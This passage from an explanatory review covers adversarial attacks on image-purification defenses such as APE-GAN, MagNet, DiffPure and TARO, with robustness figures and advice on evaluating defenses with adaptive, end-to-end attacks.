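| None | 92.80 | 84.15 | 84.15 |
| FGSM | 28.81 | 49.53 | 18.96 |
| MI-FGSM, 20 steps | 0.94 | 30.76 | 1.13 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.56 | 54.94 | 0.58 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.01 | 55.32 | 0.02 |

Under end-to-end PGD, APE-GAN was almost as vulnerable as the classifier alone. Under one-step FGSM it was more vulnerable, with 19% accuracy compared with 29% for the classifier alone. The relative gain in L2 distortion that Carlini and Wagner had measured on CIFAR-10 did not help at this perturbation limit.

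The retest is not an exact replication. Purification lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 9 points, compared with only 0.4 for Shen and colleagues, so the reimplemented generator was probably worse. Kang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, but they did not report only favorable results, since their own purifier fell to 6.58% under the 40-step attack. An adversarially trained classifier kept 45.22% accuracy in the same test, though its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 78.1%. This test compares adversarial training with purification directly, which Shen and colleagues' experiments with transferred images could not do.

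The attacker does not need the generator's gradient. In another test, Kang and colleagues passed each image through G to get the prediction but computed the gradient as if G returned its input unchanged. This is a form of BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), and it is reasonable here because a good purifier should barely change a clean image. Accuracy fell to 0.09%. Even a random search using only the defended system's output scores reduced accuracy to 24%.

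Training APE-GAN on attacks stronger than FGSM evidently didn't help much when those attacks ignored the generator. In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained versions of APE-GAN on clean images together with images from iterative attacks, including PGD. With two kinds of PGD image in the training data, the error on MNIST under classifier-only attacks was 3.2% for targeted PGD and 2.3% for untargeted C&W. When the attacker also had access to the generator, the error was at least 99.8% for targeted PGD and 98.1% for untargeted C&W. The BPDA shortcut was weaker in these tests, with an error of 73% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, so using the generator's true gradient still helps the attacker.

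Other denoising defenses have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked a denoising network that had won a defense competition. With the denoiser in place, the classifier's ImageNet accuracy was 75% against adversarial images computed on the classifier alone, but 0% against PGD on the combined network. They also cite Gu and Rigazio, who found in 2014, three years before APE-GAN, that an autoencoder placed before an MNIST classifier stopped attackers who didn't know about it but made the whole system more vulnerable to those who did.

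Newer purifiers do better but still perform poorly. *FlowPure* (2025) concludes that none of the purifiers it tested was practically viable against an attacker with full gradient access, with robust accuracy down to 43% on CIFAR-10 and below 17% on the harder CIFAR-100. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that AI agents working from images of web pages had 40% accuracy with JPEG compression when the attacker was unaware of the compression, and 8.3% when the attacker accounted for it.

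Shen and colleagues had hoped that APE-GAN could reinforce other defenses, since it doesn't change the classifier. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, with a two-step attack, adding APE-GAN cut the error of an adversarially trained classifier from 72.6% to 26.5%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, tested such combinations with end-to-end attacks and got the opposite result. Under PGD, APE-GAN lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 43.3% to 27.4%, and lowered the accuracy of two others by about 14 points each. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the loss of robustness would not have been noticeable in ordinary use.

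Their measurements also fit Carlini and Wagner's diagnosis. For a purifier they don't name, the adversarial images' average L1 distance from the originals (the sum of absolute pixel changes) rose from 7.51 to 18.68 after purification. They then retrained APE-GAN on images from attacks on the full system, which made it more robust, but the adversarially trained classifiers still performed better without it.

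## What does a sound test of a purification defense require?

Carlini and Wagner end their paper by advising people who propose defenses to try an adaptive white-box attack, one that uses the details of the particular defense, before claiming robustness. For APE-GAN, this attack needed only one change to the loss. Many other purifiers round pixel values, add random noise or run through hundreds of steps. An end-to-end attack on one of these can fail because the attack is poor, so its failure doesn't show that the defense is robust.

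In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the defenses worked largely by making the attacker's gradients useless. They broke six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, in part.

### Attack the finished system, and score each image by its worst case

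Failed attacks cannot prove that a defense is robust, however many there are, though a single successful attack can refute the claim. Athalye and colleagues therefore want the designer to finalize every detail of a defense before building the attack. If the designer then changes the defense, the attack has to account for the change.

They also point out that reporting only the strongest attack can overstate a defense's robustness. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the test images. Reporting either one alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tried both would succeed on every image. An image should count as robust only if it survives all the attacks.

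### Assume that the attacker can train a copy

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen conceded that Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled their purifier every time in the white-box case. They relied on secrecy instead. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each run, so the attacker can't know which one will process an image. Meng and Chen compared the autoencoders to the keys of a cipher and reported that choosing one at random raised accuracy under the attack from 0 to 80%.

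Carlini and Wagner broke this version without learning any of the defender's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, none of them among the defender's 16, and searched for a single image that would fool all 32 at once:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here ℓⱼ is the loss from the APE-GAN attack, computed through the j-th autoencoder and with a confidence of 1 instead of 0. In the last term, Dⱼ is the score one of MagNet's detectors gives the image, and τⱼ is the threshold above which that detector rejects it. As a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%.

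The resulting images fooled the defender's MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Their mean L2 distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on the classifier alone.

The comparison with cipher keys fails because autoencoders trained on the same pictures for the same task compute much the same function. An image that fools 32 of them will probably fool the next one, whereas breaking one cipher key doesn't help an attacker break another. Lu and colleagues later got past MagNet with an L1-based attack designed without taking the defense into account. However, they had to train their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original's strong results, so their version may have been easier to attack.

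More recent evidence suggests that keeping a purifier secret gives little protection, even when the attacker uses a quite different kind of purifier to compute the perturbations. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations through one diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, followed by a standard ImageNet classifier. They then tested the perturbed images on eight other purifiers, each followed by the same classifier: two blurring filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with no pixel changed by more than 4/255.

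The attacker in this experiment knew the exact classifier, so the result applies to cases where only the purifier is hidden. The shared classifier doesn't fully explain the result, however, because perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion methods. Wang and colleagues list APE-GAN among known purifiers but did not test it.

### Find a gradient that works

APE-GAN's generator is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation gives the attacker a good gradient. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense can degrade the gradient. It can use steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can use random steps, which give a different gradient on every run. It can also use a long chain of steps, in which the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

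Their answer to the first problem is BPDA, the shortcut that Kang and colleagues later tried on APE-GAN. Take a purifier that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel of 0.53, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent doesn't move. Yet a pixel of 0.56 would become 0.6, which might change the label. BPDA runs the real purifier g and the classifier f forward, but gives g a slope of 1 in the backward direction, where it computes the gradient:

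∇f(g(x)) at x′ ≈ ∇f at the point g(x′)

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so it usually needs more steps. The attack can replace the slope of 1 with the slope of any smooth function that resembles the purifier, but only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used the substitute function in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed.

When a purifier is random, attackers average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. One of the nine defenses randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over all the possible patterns as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of patterns reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

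Two of the nine were purifiers built on generative models. One of them, PixelDefend, replaces an image with a nearby one that is more probable under its model. Its designers thought an end-to-end attack was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 9%.

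Like APE-GAN, Defense-GAN uses a GAN, but its generator G generates digits from random noise z, as in the original GAN. For each input, the defense searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues first avoided this search by finding images among the generator's own outputs that were close to a real digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so Defense-GAN would have an accuracy of 0% if it worked exactly as intended.

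In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and shifts the adversarial images slightly, which is often enough to undo the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time, so the defense's robust accuracy is at most 55%. That remaining accuracy seems to come from errors in the search rather than from the idea behind the defense.

How can a tester tell that an attack is too weak? Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs:

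- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it;
- the attack fails on some images even with unlimited distortion;
- random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none;
- a much larger distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Kang and colleagues' retest of APE-GAN could reveal only some of the signs of a weak attack, and it showed none of them. Forty steps of PGD did far more damage than one-step FGSM or a random search. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that an attack is strong, but this one could hardly have done more damage.

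### Diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purification combines all three difficulties or comes close to it. The best-known version, DiffPure, first mixes the image x with random noise ε,

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

and a network trained on clean images then removes the noise in many small steps. A smaller α drowns out more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. The hope is that the network redraws the picture without the perturbation.

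Backpropagation through the whole chain normally stores every step's calculations, which takes more memory than most testers have. DiffPure was therefore tested with an approximate gradient, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead store only the intermediate images and repeat each step's calculations when the gradient passes back through it. This technique, called checkpointing, gives the exact gradient with constant memory but takes about twice the computing time.

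The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. "Any of ten" means the attack counts as successful if at least one of ten purified copies gets the wrong label.

| Attacker's gradient | How the defense is scored | Tested by | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | average of 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 86.1 |
| Approximate | single purification | DiffPure's designers | 70.6 |
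| Exact | single purification | Kassis and colleagues | 48.1 |
| Exact | average of 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 42.8 |
| Exact | majority vote of ten | Kassis and colleagues | 39.5 |
| Exact | any of ten | Kassis and colleagues | 17.2 |

The classifiers and test images vary, and Du and colleagues used only 510 images while Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, used 256, so differences of a few points mean little. The choice of gradient has a far larger effect. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, barely lowers DiffPure's accuracy, presumably because a slope of 1 poorly approximates a process that adds heavy noise to the image and then regenerates it. For another purifier, which makes 1,500 small random moves toward more probable images, Du and colleagues measured 49.8% accuracy under BPDA and 6.1% with the exact gradient.

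Even checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues report errors in every earlier implementation they examined. In one case, rounding in a software library could make the backward pass evaluate the denoising network at slightly different times from the forward pass. The most striking case is MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Its reported robust accuracy was over 92%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. When the attack included them, accuracy under a majority vote fell to 25–28%.

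The last rows of the table differ because they answer different questions. If each purification of an attacked image gives the wrong label with probability p, the chance of at least one error in ten tries is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If an attack has a probability p = 0.1 of fooling the classifier after each purification, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, whereas a majority vote of ten would almost never be wrong. "Any of ten" is the right measure for a spam filter, because the sender can try again. If the defender can run several purifications per image, the majority vote is fairer. A single purification is a poor measure of either rate. When Du and colleagues repeated an attack three times on the same 60 images, the single-purification score ranged from 48% to 58%, while averages over 50 purifications stayed between 55% and 58%.

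A tester who runs only AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, may overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that PGD with averaging over random draws was more effective than AutoAttack against these purifiers.

Kassis and colleagues also tried a low-frequency attack, which passes the image through a series of blurring filters, with a separate adjustable filter at each pixel, so that changes spread smoothly over an area. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbors, and added noise masks such changes well. Under the low-frequency attack, DiffPure with a majority vote had about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the attack limits a learned measure of visual similarity rather than a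 norm. Still, a defense that holds within an L-infinity limit but fails against smooth changes of similar visibility is not much use in practice.

Kassis and colleagues prove a theorem that they say shows the attack optimizes the denoising network's parameters. This wording is confusing because the parameters never change. A plainer reading is that a gradient attack steers the purifier itself toward outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner had drawn the same conclusion about APE-GAN's generator.

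### A purifier that has held up so far

Recent results are mixed. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) describes a purifier that corrects the image in small steps. At each step, it adds different amounts of noise to copies of the image, denoises each copy and moves the image toward a combination of the results. The copies with heavy noise lose most of the perturbation, while those with light noise preserve the details.

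TARO-2, the version with two noise levels, kept 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an approximate gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop of corrections, accuracy fell to 71.1%, a drop similar to those of earlier diffusion purifiers. However, a variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5% under the full attack and 90.1% under the low-frequency attack that had defeated DiffPure. The adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison reached only about 65% under PGD.

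Wesego and Rooshenas had better evidence than MimicDiffusion's designers did. They attacked the purifier and classifier together, averaged over random draws, and warned that ignoring higher-order gradients inflates the results for this kind of defense. When they removed a step in their purifier that blocks part of the gradient, accuracy fell by only one or two points, but they ran this check with the approximate gradient.

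The full attack covered only 128 images, so the 87.5% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. The low-frequency attack covered 64. Nobody outside the team seems to have attacked TARO yet, so its robustness remains unsettled. The stronger variant also depends on a model trained on examples of known attacks, as APE-GAN did, so a natural next test is an attack unlike those examples. Another useful test would steadily raise the attack's distortion limit. If accuracy stayed high even at limits that allow any picture to turn into any other, the attack would be at fault.

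### Match the claim to the test

A designer may have good reasons to defend only against weaker attackers, but the claim should then say so. Athalye and colleagues note that papers use labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for slightly different attackers. Instead of redefining the labels, they list what an attacker may or may not have: the architecture, the parameters, the training method and data, the random choices or only their distribution, and the ability to submit queries. Their example of a complete claim includes the attacker's access, the accuracy, the norm and the distortion limit. Such a list would have made clear that the "white-box" attacker in Shen and colleagues' paper ignored the generator.

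*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard. Its purifier is a network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. The network is trained on iterative attacks of varying strengths against ten different classifiers, whereas APE-GAN was trained on FGSM images at one strength. After each classifier, training tends to switch to one that behaves differently and has been used less. Liu and colleagues claim robustness only against transfer attacks, where the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, but they also tested stronger attackers and published the results.

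The table gives accuracy in percent on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, under iterative FGSM with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| What the attacker has | No defense | Adversarial training | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.4 | 58.4 | 74.9 |
| An unrelated network | 1.7 | 56.3 | 70.3 |
| A retrained copy of the defended system | 3.4 | 29.2 | 54.4 |
| The defended system itself | 0.03 | 15.4 | 0.1 |

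MAPE is clearly the better choice against an attacker with an unrelated network, and it reduces accuracy on clean images only a little, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker with full access. Testing only with one-step FGSM would have missed this weakness, because MAPE kept 22% accuracy under that attack even when the attacker had full access, slightly more than adversarial training did.

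The row for the retrained copy matters most. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries. An attacker who knows how Liu and colleagues trained MAPE can train a copy, or 32 copies, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet. MAPE's 54.4% may fall under an attack on many copies at once.
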